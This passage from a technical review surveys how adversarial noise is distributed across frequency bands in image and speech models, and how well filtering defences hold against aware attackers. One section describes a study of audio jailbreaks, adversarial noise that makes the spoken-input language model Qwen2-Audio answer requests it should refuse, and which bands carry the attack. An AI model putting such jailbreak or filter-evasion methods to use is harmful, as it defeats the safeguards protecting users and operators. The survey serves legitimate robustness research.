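g·δ = Σ_b g_b·δ_b

where the sum runs over the frequency bands, and g_b and δ_b are the parts of g and δ in band b. Under an l2 budget, the best δ points the same way as g, so a band with 10% of the gradient's energy receives 10% of the noise's energy. An l-infinity budget blurs this, because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient. The signs of a pure wave form a square wave, which has 8/π², or 81%, of its energy at the original frequency and the other 19% at three, five, seven and more times that frequency.

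The gradient depends on the training data and on how the model is built and trained. The attacker can also confine the search to a chosen band.

### The Fourier sensitivity map

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured a model's sensitivity to each frequency without using gradients. For each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies, they scaled a single wave to a fixed l2 norm, added it to or subtracted it from many images, and recorded the error rate. They call the resulting grid of error rates a Fourier heat map.

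An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to waves of norm 4 at all but the very lowest frequencies. An ordinary ImageNet network gave much the same map. These waves are large (a budget of 8/255 allows a norm of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10), but they were not tuned to the image, so the map shows the network's average response to untuned noise. A tuned perturbation in the same band would do more damage.

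Yin and colleagues use the map to explain why removing high frequencies does not make a model robust. PGD noise against their ordinary model had a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do. A caption in the paper describes this noise as uniform across frequencies, which can also be true because even uniform noise has a larger share of high-frequency energy than a photograph. But the model also failed under most low-frequency waves, so an attacker who searches there should find errors easily. They conclude that we should not expect JPEG compression, or any other method that works by removing high frequencies, to withstand a worst-case attack.

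They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed low-pass filter in front of it. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on blurred images, but fell from 90% to 82% on foggy images and from 82% to 69% on images with altered contrast. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency, so the filter had made the network more dependent on the band they disturb.

### The training data

One explanation for high-frequency noise is that the high frequencies of photographs help predict the label, so training teaches the model to use them. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight images for which a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. To a person, the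 low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. If a model relies on content that people can't see, an attacker can change that content without anyone noticing.

Eight selected images can't show how common this is. A broader test in the same paper gave less favourable results. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts of images scored between 9% and 20% on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%, while networks trained only on low-frequency parts scored 62% to 77%. But the test is harsh on the high-frequency networks, because ordinary images contain full-strength low frequencies that were absent from their training. Yin and colleagues showed that high-frequency content can be predictive by using the same high-pass filter in training and testing on ImageNet. They got above 50% accuracy from images in which a person sees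 almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If blurring an image changes the model's correct answer to a wrong one, then the blurred image is an adversarial example for any budget larger than its distance from the original. The argument is valid, but that distance is often far larger than the usual budgets. In the earlier Haar block with a sharp edge, deleting the high-frequency band changed every pixel by 80 steps, ten times a budget of 8.

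How much a model depends on high frequencies varies by dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNet-18 models with PGD, took the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and split it into 64 DCT frequencies. For ordinary models, the gradient was concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images). They conclude that adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are neither a high- nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They measured the model's sensitivity at each frequency and treated it as proportional to the noise itself, which holds for a small l2 perturbation of a nearly linear model but not in general.

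In a second experiment, without attacks, Maiya and colleagues trained models on images with some frequencies randomly deleted and then tested them on normal images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Heavy deletion in the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. So the ImageNet models depended on the lowest frequencies much more than the CIFAR-10 models, which could still work from higher ones.

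Image size is an obvious possible explanation, but Maiya and colleagues report the same behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and retraining their models. Size could matter because a 32-pixel row, as in CIFAR-10, holds at most 16 cycles of a wave, while a 224-pixel row, a common size for ImageNet, holds up to 112. A wave with 14 cycles across the picture is therefore near the top of the range on CIFAR-10 but in the lowest eighth of it on ImageNet. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attribute their low-frequency attack's lack of advantage on CIFAR-10 to image size, arguing that such small images lack a rich spectrum.

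Image size alone also doesn't seem to explain the results on CIFAR-100. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacked ResNet-18 models using PGD with a budget of 8/255. They kept either the lowest or the highest frequencies of each perturbation, in equal numbers, and added the result to the clean image. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The two CIFAR sets have images of the same size and similar content, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so the classification task may matter as well as the images. Huang, Lin and colleagues don't test this. They suggest that attacks concentrate wherever the model is sensitive, but their sensitivity maps show both CIFAR models as vulnerable at both low and high frequencies,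 so the maps don't explain the difference.

### How the model is built

Models trained on the same images can be vulnerable in different frequency bands. A network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training images, so many solutions are possible, and its architecture influences which one training reaches. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) propose that the small filters in ordinary convolutional networks push training towards solutions that use high frequencies.

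The hypothesis is based on the Fourier uncertainty principle: a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A filter three pixels wide can separate two waves only if their frequencies differ by roughly a third of a cycle per pixel, and the whole range runs up to half a cycle per pixel. A filter 32 pixels wide can separate waves that are 1/32 of a cycle per pixel apart. However, a narrow filter doesn't have to favour high frequencies. The three-pixel filter (1, 2, 1)/4 passes low frequencies and blocks the highest one completely. The hypothesis is therefore about which filters training tends to find, and it can only be tested by experiment.

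Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a convolutional network with narrow filters, a convolutional network with filters as wide as the image, a locally connected network, and a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit. The locally connected network also had narrow filters, but with separate weights at each position, whereas a convolution reuses one filter everywhere. PGD noise against the narrow convolutional network had the most energy at high frequencies, and adding layers increased it. This effect was much weaker in the locally connected network, so it depends on reusing the filter across positions as well as on the filter being narrow. The architectures didn't differ on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency content, so architecture seems to matter only when the data has high-frequency features to learn.

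They then planted an artificial clue. Each class got its own faint pattern, hidden in a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, in both the training and the test images. The strength of the pattern varied by ring to allow for the strength of the images there. A linear network that ignores the clue scores about 41% at best. The versions with three hidden layers scored:

| Network | Low-frequency clue | Middle | High |
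|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow convolution | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 40% | 41% |

All four networks learned the low-frequency clue, but only the narrow convolution made good use of the other clues. This is good evidence about what such networks learn, but weaker evidence about adversarial noise. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between the spectrum of the learned features and that of the noise was only 0.24 to 0.50.

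Vision transformers provide a further test because they use almost no convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three on CIFAR-10, with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and compared them with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. PGD noise against all three had more energy at low frequencies than noise against the ResNet. Smaller patches gave higher-frequency noise, while using separate weights for each patch in the first layer shifted the noise to even lower frequencies. In filtering tests, Chen and colleagues also found that the attack on transformers lay at low and middle frequencies. PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images against every version of Ortega Caro and colleagues' transformers. A transformer may even be harder to protect with a denoiser that edits only detail coefficients, because more of the noise falls in the approximation.

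### How the model is trained

Adversarial training replaces training images with attacked ones. At each step, an attack searches for the most harmful perturbation within the budget, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so the model classifies the attacked image correctly. Yin and colleagues found that PGD noise against a model trained this way, unlike noise against an ordinary model, is concentrated at low frequencies and has a spectrum like that of natural images. The sensitivity map changes accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model resisted high-frequency waves far better than the ordinary one but was slightly worse at the lowest frequencies. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a similar difference on ImageNet, where perturbations computed on an adversarially trained model had more low-frequency energy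 than those from a conventional one.

Many papers say that adversarial training shifts a model's sensitivity from high to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues argue that this description fits CIFAR-10 but not the larger datasets, where ordinary models are already most sensitive at low and middle frequencies. On those datasets, adversarial training concentrates the sensitivity further and makes the model more robust across the whole spectrum.

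It would be easy to infer that adversarially trained models are robust *because* they ignore high frequencies. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested this by training a model on low-pass-filtered images, without any attacks, and comparing it with an ordinary and an adversarially trained one. All three are ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on heavily blurred images | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) |
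|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass images only | 92.0% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The model trained on low-pass images hardly used high frequencies, yet it had no resistance to PGD. The noise was now concentrated in the low frequencies that the model did use. The result was the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where robust accuracy was zero. The adversarially trained model must therefore use the low frequencies differently. Huang, Lin and colleagues think it relies more on outlines than on texture, which would explain why it performs best on heavily blurred images.

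Wang and colleagues found the same limit using a different method. They noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters in their first layer, so they smoothed the filters of an ordinary network by blending each weight with its neighbours. Robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% robust accuracy and 70.7% clean accuracy.

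Maiya and colleagues also confined the attacks used in training to particular frequency bands. Models trained against one band resisted attacks in that band. Training against middle or high frequencies protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies too, more so than training against low frequencies did. They then combined a low-frequency perturbation, weighted by λ, with a high-frequency one, weighted by 1 − λ. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, raising λ made the models more robust but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter more for that dataset. Robustness also fell steeply on ImageNet at λ = 0.9, which they attribute to neglect of the lower part of the high range. The low-frequency training included some high-frequency noise, because these were l-infinity perturbations and, as Maiya and colleagues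 acknowledge, the sign step leaks energy from low frequencies into high ones.

They present their results as contradicting Yin and colleagues, who had trained a model on random noise with the same spectrum as fog and found that its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The results conflict less than that suggests, because the fog-noise model did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves and only got worse on fog. Fog and random noise can have the same energy in every band and still affect a model differently, because band energies don't measure how the waves line up with one another and with the image.

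### What the attacker chooses

When an attack is free to use every band, its noise shows which bands give the most effect for the budget, but attacks confined to the other bands may still work. In the linear approximation, an unrestricted l2 attack with budget ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖, and an attack confined to band b raises it by ε‖g_b‖. The ratio ‖g_b‖/‖g‖ is the square root of the band's share of the gradient's energy. If a band holds 10% of that energy, the unrestricted attack puts 10% of its noise energy there and gets 10% of its effect from it. An attack that uses the whole budget in that band gets √0.1, or 32%, of the full effect. Against an undefended model, a third of PGD's full effect is often enough for the attack to succeed.

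Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, optimised perturbations within chosen wavelet bands at a budget of 8/255, with full knowledge of the model. The models scored:

| Bands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 75.3% | 87.9% |
| LL | 3.1% | 0.01% | 59.0% |
| LH | 7.1% | 0.01% | 78.5% |
| HL | 6.6% | 0.01% | 72.7% |
| HH | 13.8% | 0.54% | 80.6% |
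| LH, HL and HH | 1.0% | 0.01% | 70.0% |
| All four | 0.2% | 0.01% | 58.4% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and its model was much shallower than the ResNet-50 used for the other two datasets. On all three, HH was the least effective band to attack alone, but attacking it still destroyed most of the accuracy on the colour images. In Niu and colleagues' removal test, the HH part of an ordinary PGD perturbation left an ImageNet classifier at 70% accuracy. The datasets and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but one would expect about this much difference between an attack built for HH and the HH remainder of a general attack. *WaveTransform* also doesn't separate the bands perfectly, because each run started from random noise in all bands, and clipping pixels to the budget spreads some of the perturbation into bands that the attack wasn't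 meant to use.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted a white-box attack on ImageNet images to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared size of the perturbation was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, so its l2 norm was about 1.6 times as large. The success rate fell to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and to 56% with 147.

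In the linear approximation, the mean squared size needed for a given effect is inversely proportional to the band's share of the gradient's energy. The factor of 2.5 therefore implies that about 40% of this model's gradient energy lies in a band with under 2% of the dimensions. If the gradient were spread evenly over all frequencies, the factor would be 64. The 40% is only an estimate, because networks aren't linear, but it supports Maiya and colleagues' finding that ImageNet models are most sensitive at fairly low frequencies. Guo and colleagues similarly found that random low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than random noise of equal size over all frequencies, and the best range was again the lowest eighth.

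To test whether a smaller search space explains why low-frequency attacks work well, Sharma and colleagues confined the same attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies of ImageNet images. The low-frequency attack always did better than the other restricted attacks, including the one confined to the same number of random frequencies, so the choice of band itself matters.

The low-frequency attack was less effective than an unrestricted one against an ordinarily trained network. Against an adversarially trained network, it was more effective when the attack had only one step, and nearly as effective after ten. Its advantage was largest against four defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. One used a trained denoiser and another used median smoothing. These steps added almost no protection against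 low-frequency noise, even though the attacker had computed the noise without taking them into account. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences had relied on the noise being high-frequency.

The attacker's goal can also narrow the noise to almost a single frequency. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained an attack to work on images from unseen datasets without knowledge of the target model. The noise it produced was mainly one sine wave per colour channel, and optimising three sine waves directly worked about as well. Yin and colleagues had already found that certain single waves of norm 24 reduce an ImageNet model's accuracy to below 10% while leaving the picture recognisable.

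Confining noise to low frequencies can make it easier to see. At a budget of 16/255, the competition's limit, Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. They question whether the l-infinity norm is a good measure of visibility. Low-frequency noise seems to stop being visible at smaller budgets. Maiya and colleagues, who used 4/255 on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, describe their low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible.

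## Where does adversarial noise lie in audio, and does filtering remove it?

Many defences for speech recognisers simply adapt image defences, as Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. Filtering out high frequencies is an obvious defence to adapt. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) tested it on images but left open whether it would work for speech.

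Filtering might work better on speech than on photographs. A photograph can have important detail at any frequency, but a voice has a fairly fixed frequency range, and a recording usually extends beyond it. A filter could therefore remove noise outside that range and lose little speech.

### Speech, hearing and the mel scale

Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second, which captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, put the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. On that estimate, the ranges below 300 Hz and above 5,000 Hz, which total 3,300 Hz, carry little speech but still reach the recogniser, so an attacker can put noise there.

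Hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. Most speech systems copy this by measuring energy in bands of equal width on the mel scale, which stretches the low frequencies and compresses the high ones. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, use the formula

Mel(f) = 1125 · ln(1 + f/700)

with f in hertz. The range from 0 to 8,000 Hz is about 2,835 mels long, and the top octave, 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, takes up only 24% of it. If 20 overlapping filters divide the range evenly in mels, the lowest covers about 190 Hz and the highest about 1,860 Hz. A recogniser with mel features therefore measures the high frequencies coarsely, but it does measure them. (The DWT, by contrast, gives the top octave half of all its coefficients.)

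A recording can also contain sounds that people can't hear. Each frequency has a hearing threshold, the level below which people can't hear it even in a quiet room. Thresholds are highest at the lowest and highest audible frequencies. A loud tone raises the thresholds of nearby frequencies, which is called frequency masking. The tone also hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it ends and, to a lesser extent, just before it starts, which is called temporal masking.

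Masking happens most easily between two sounds in the same critical band, a range of frequencies that the inner ear processes together. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, note that critical bands are wider at high frequencies, which makes high frequencies attractive to an attacker who wants the noise to go unheard. Some attacks constrain their search to keep the noise below the masking thresholds, so where the noise lies depends on human hearing as well as on the recogniser's gradient.

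### Noise that stands out against the speech

Nielsen and Tan compare the spectra of one sentence, "I don't know you from Adam", before and after a white-box attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They plot each version's long-term average spectrum, which is the energy at each frequency averaged over the whole recording, and the average absolute difference between the two spectrograms. Speech has much less energy at high frequencies, so the adversarial noise there is larger relative to the speech.

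This is a relative measure, so evenly spread noise would stand out at the top of the frequency range too, as it does in photographs. One sentence also can't show what is typical.

The contrast is still useful for detecting attacks. Nielsen and Tan trained small convolutional networks to tell attacked half-second blocks of audio from clean ones, using several sets of filters. These included the ordinary mel set and its mirror image, which has narrow filters at high frequencies and wide ones at low frequencies. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked block as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

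| Trained on | Tested on | Mel filters | Inverse mel filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | White-box attack | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| White-box attack | Black-box attack | 0.576 | 0.946 |
| Black-box attack | White-box attack | 0.527 | 0.672 |
| Black-box attack | Black-box attack | 0.983 | 0.991 |

Finer resolution at high frequencies improved detection in every case, most of all for attacks the detector had not been trained on. Detectors trained and tested on pauses also did better than those trained and tested on speech (0.993 against 0.944 with the inverse filters), which makes sense because a pause contains little besides the noise. Background sounds such as a busy café or many voices talking made detection much harder. These results are all consistent with adversarial noise being easy to detect where the speech is weak. We can't tell from them which part of the noise the recogniser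 responds to, because that requires removing parts of the noise.

### Removing bands from the perturbation

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a removal test on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts spoken input. They used 520 recordings with adversarial noise meant to make the model answer requests it should refuse. With all the noise in place, the attack's success rate was 0.77, as judged by another language model.

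The frequency range was first divided into eight bands of equal width in mels. Removing the highest band from the perturbation reduced the attack's success rate to 0.05, while removing the lowest reduced it to 0.24. The higher bands are much wider in hertz and contained more of the perturbation's energy. Energy share alone predicted the ranking of the eight bands almost perfectly (Spearman's ρ = 0.95), so the difference may reflect how much energy was removed rather than its frequency.

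So the researchers moved the borders until each band held an eighth of the energy. Removing any one of these bands left success between 0.07 and 0.16. This second test used a different judge model, so the comparison with 0.77 is less direct. However, with the same judge, success was 0.75 to 0.79 when they only made the whole perturbation slightly quieter, so the starting point was probably similar.

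The perturbation's absolute energy wasn't skewed toward the high frequencies either. Frequencies below 1,000 Hz make up an eighth of the range, so evenly spread noise would have 12.5% of its energy there. The perturbation had 23%, although over three quarters of its energy was still above 1,000 Hz.

The result is almost the reverse of what Niu and colleagues found for images, where removing one wavelet band from a PGD perturbation left most photographs misclassified. The difference could arise because an image attack succeeds with any of many wrong labels, while the attack on Qwen2-Audio has to produce one particular kind of response, which a fairly small disturbance may prevent. Neither study tests this explanation.

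Chen, Kim and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, filtered the perturbation alone. No real filter can do this, so they don't present any of their band removals as a working defence, and they warn that filtering out a band may suppress useful speech.

### Filters against an attacker who ignores them

Pizarro and colleagues tested a low-pass filter on real mixtures of speech and noise. It passes everything below 7,000 Hz and blocks everything above 7,500 Hz, so it removes roughly the top tenth of the range. They combined it with slow feature analysis, which looks for the slowest-changing signal that can be computed from the recording. Their version takes each pair of neighbouring samples, adds their squares and their product, rescales these five values so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, and keeps the one combination that changes least from one moment to the next. (Without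 the squares and the product, that combination would normally be the sum of the two samples, which is itself a mild low-pass filter.)

The recogniser handled only spoken digits, and the attacker used PGD to make it output a different string of digits. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words in the reference text. When the reference is the attacker's text, a low WER means that the attack worked.

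| Processing | WER on clean speech | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The low-pass filter did not measurably worsen recognition of clean speech, and it made the attacks much less effective. The protection came from applying the filter at test time. A recogniser trained on low-pass speech but attacked with the filter switched off scored 11.78%, about as bad as the ordinary recogniser.

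A defence can stop an attack without restoring the correct transcript. In the paper's example, a speaker says "five seven" and the attack turns it into "eight six five". After either the low-pass filter or slow feature analysis, the recogniser outputs "five five", which is still wrong. The low-pass filter's success in stopping the attack also doesn't show that most of the noise was above 7,000 Hz. In the Qwen2-Audio test, removing any one of eight bands with equal energy stopped most of the attacks, so a filter that removed a band from the middle of the range might have worked here too.

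*WaveGuard*, by Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), transcribes a recording before and after processing and flags it as adversarial if the two transcripts differ too much. The processing therefore only has to change the transcript of an adversarial recording. One of the five kinds of processing uses a pair of shelf filters to reduce, but not remove, frequencies above 1.5 times and below 0.1 times the recording's spectral centroid, which is its average frequency weighted by strength. Detection with these filters had an AUC of 1.00 against a standard targeted attack.

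Perfect detection here is a poor measure of how much noise the filter removed. In one of the paper's examples, the attack makes the recogniser transcribe the audio as "browse to evil dot com", and after filtering the transcript is "srown to withe cot gom". The two transcripts differ enough for the attack to be detected, but most of the attacker's phrase is still recognisable and nothing remains of the original sentence ("i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about"). Lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, or rounding the samples to 6 bits, recovered most of the original.

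Speaker recognition, where the model identifies who is talking, is a harder test for a defence when the attacker will accept any wrong name. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares 22 ways of processing the recording or the features computed from it. The tests used ten speakers and an l-infinity budget of 0.002, about 66 steps on the 16-bit scale of −32,768 to 32,767. The next table shows accuracy for some of these methods when the attacker doesn't know about the processing. The l2 attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error with a chosen margin κ.

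| Processing | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | l2 attack, κ = 0 | κ = 20 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 91.0% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Lower sampling rate | 91.8% | 0.3% | 77.2% | 39.3% | 0.7% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 61.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 49.9% |
| Added random noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 78.5% |

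The low-pass filter appears to work very well against the weakest attack and not at all against the strongest. At κ = 0, the attacker stops as soon as the model gives a wrong name, so removing a little of the noise restores the right one. At κ = 50, the error has such a large margin that the noise left after filtering is still enough to cause it. PGD behaves like the high-margin attack because it keeps increasing the loss after the model has made a mistake.

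Adding random noise worked best of the methods in the table, even though it removes none of the attacker's perturbation from any band. This suggests that most of the benefit came from disturbing a finely tuned pattern. If the attack had depended on high frequencies alone, the low-pass filter should have done much better.

Compression can also look effective if it is tested only against weak attacks. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, describes MP3 and AMR (a codec for telephone speech) as effective at removing adversarial components that people can't hear. Both discard what listeners are unlikely to miss. In the speaker-recognition tests, accuracy with MP3 was 87% against the l2 attack at κ = 0 but 0.0% against ten-step PGD. With AMR, it was 95% against the l2 attack and 6.4% against PGD.

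### Filters against an attacker who knows about them

An attacker who knows that a filter blocks some frequencies can put the noise in the others. Since a filter is easy to differentiate, the attacker only has to include it in the gradient computation, and the optimization then keeps the noise out of the blocked band.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, which they retrained with the filters in place on 81 hours of read newspaper text. In one experiment they used only a band-pass filter and made it progressively narrower. The attacker knew everything about the system and tried to make it transcribe each of 20 recordings as a chosen phrase. The researchers measured the noise by its signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), averaged over short segments. A lower ratio means louder noise, and a difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy.

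| Frequencies kept | WER on clean speech | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB |

Between the first row and the last, the filter removes 60% of the band available to the attacker, but the noise becomes only 0.55 dB louder, about 13% more energy. The attacker put more noise into the remaining frequencies. The attack failed more often once the filter cut everything above 3,000 Hz. The averages cover only successful attacks, so the last row excludes the nine recordings on which the attack failed and probably understates the noise needed on a typical recording.

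*DOMPTEUR*'s main defence adds a psychoacoustic filter, which works on the size of each component instead of its frequency. It computes a hearing threshold H for each time n and frequency k of the spectrogram S, taking masking into account, and keeps a component only if it exceeds that threshold by a margin Φ:

T(n, k) = S(n, k) if |S(n, k)| > H(n, k) + Φ, otherwise 0

This is hard thresholding on a spectrogram, with a threshold that depends on the surrounding sound. At Φ = 0 it deletes what people can't hear. Higher settings also delete sounds that are faintly audible. The next results are for 50 recordings, with a band-pass filter of 200 to 7,000 Hz in place and an attacker who may add as much noise as necessary:

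| System | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Deleting only inaudible sound left every attack successful and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the adversarial recordings by about 2.4 dB. The defence becomes strong when it also deletes audible sound. When the ratio is below 0 dB, the noise has more energy than the speech, and 355 listeners in an online test could easily tell such recordings from clean ones. The word error rate on clean speech rose moderately, from 5.90% for the unmodified system to 6.10% with both filters at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14.

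The paper's headline figure, an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, is the difference between 8.71 dB for hidden attacks on unmodified Kaldi and −15.62 dB at Φ = 12, where only two of 50 attacks succeeded. The increase is much smaller at the milder settings.

The zero at Φ = 14 may also be partly due to how the attack handles the mask. The attacker's gradient is set to zero wherever the filter has deleted a component, so it doesn't reflect that making a component just below the threshold slightly louder would let it through. A common remedy is to apply the real filter when computing the output but treat it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. That might find attacks that this one misses.

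In *WaveGuard*, Hussain and colleagues used this remedy on the filters and the rounding, and wrote differentiable versions of the other three kinds of processing. Their attacker has to make the recogniser output the chosen phrase both before and after processing. The third column below gives the AUC against this attacker, and the last two give the noise needed to bring the AUC below 0.5.

| Processing | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, attacker aware | Largest change per sample | Loudness relative to speech |
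|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Shelf filters | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

When an attacker adapts to the shelf filters, their detection falls from perfect to slightly worse than guessing, and the noise has to be 1.2 dB louder. Lowering the sampling rate to 6,000 samples per second is a harsher filter because it removes everything above 3,000 Hz. Getting past it requires noise 12.6 dB louder, but that noise is still a little quieter relative to the recording than a quiet room's background noise is relative to someone talking (about −31 dB).

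The last two methods rebuild the recording from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the energy in 80 mel bands over time, discards the phase, then estimates a waveform that fits. Linear predictive coding describes each 25-millisecond window by 20 coefficients of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, and drives that filter with random noise. With changes limited to 500 steps, the AUC stayed at 0.97 for mel inversion and 0.94 for linear predictive coding, and the attacker needed plainly audible noise to defeat either method. Hussain and colleagues argue that noise can survive these methods only if it changes how the speech sounds.

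Part of that strength may arise because the attack search is difficult. At 500 steps, the attacks on these two methods often failed to fool the recogniser even on the unprocessed recording (34% and 43% success, against 91% to 100% for the other three). Mehlman and colleagues use a related method, adding random noise to the mel spectrogram before rebuilding the audio. They report better robustness under white-box PGD than from randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and combines the model's answers over many random draws.

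In speaker recognition, Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not build a stronger PGD attack against the low-pass and band-pass filters because the ordinary one had already reduced accuracy to zero. Adding random noise had been an effective defense, but it became much less effective when the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. Some constant-bit-rate compression formats remained effective, but only against attackers who computed gradients as if compression changed nothing. The researchers found this approximation poor for those formats and concluded that an attacker would need a better one. It is therefore unclear whether the formats are hard to attack or only hard to differentiate.

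Filtering also combined badly with adversarial training. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained a second speaker model with a low-pass or band-pass filter in front, its accuracy on clean test recordings was about 2%. Their best combination instead grouped similar short frames of the recording's features and replaced each group with its average, starting the grouping from random frames each time. With adversarial training, this gave 97.8% clean accuracy and 93.7% under a ten-step PGD attack that took the defense into account, compared with 95.7% and 58.2% for adversarial training alone. Stronger attacks reduced the advantage over adversarial training alone to 13.6 percentage points.

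### Attacks that change levels instead of adding noise

The filters above all rely on the attacker having added something that the defender could in principle remove. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead turns the recording's own mel bands up or down. Each band gets one gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for the whole recording, much like the effect of a different microphone or room. The attack is a version of PGD that sums the signs of the gradient over time before adjusting each gain.

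This leaves the attacker only 128 gains to adjust for one of the two models and 64 for the other. Accuracy still fell substantially on environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments, and on most of them the attack did significantly better than a random search over the same gains. Adversarial training against such filters recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it slightly reduced clean accuracy and took up to ten times as long as normal training.

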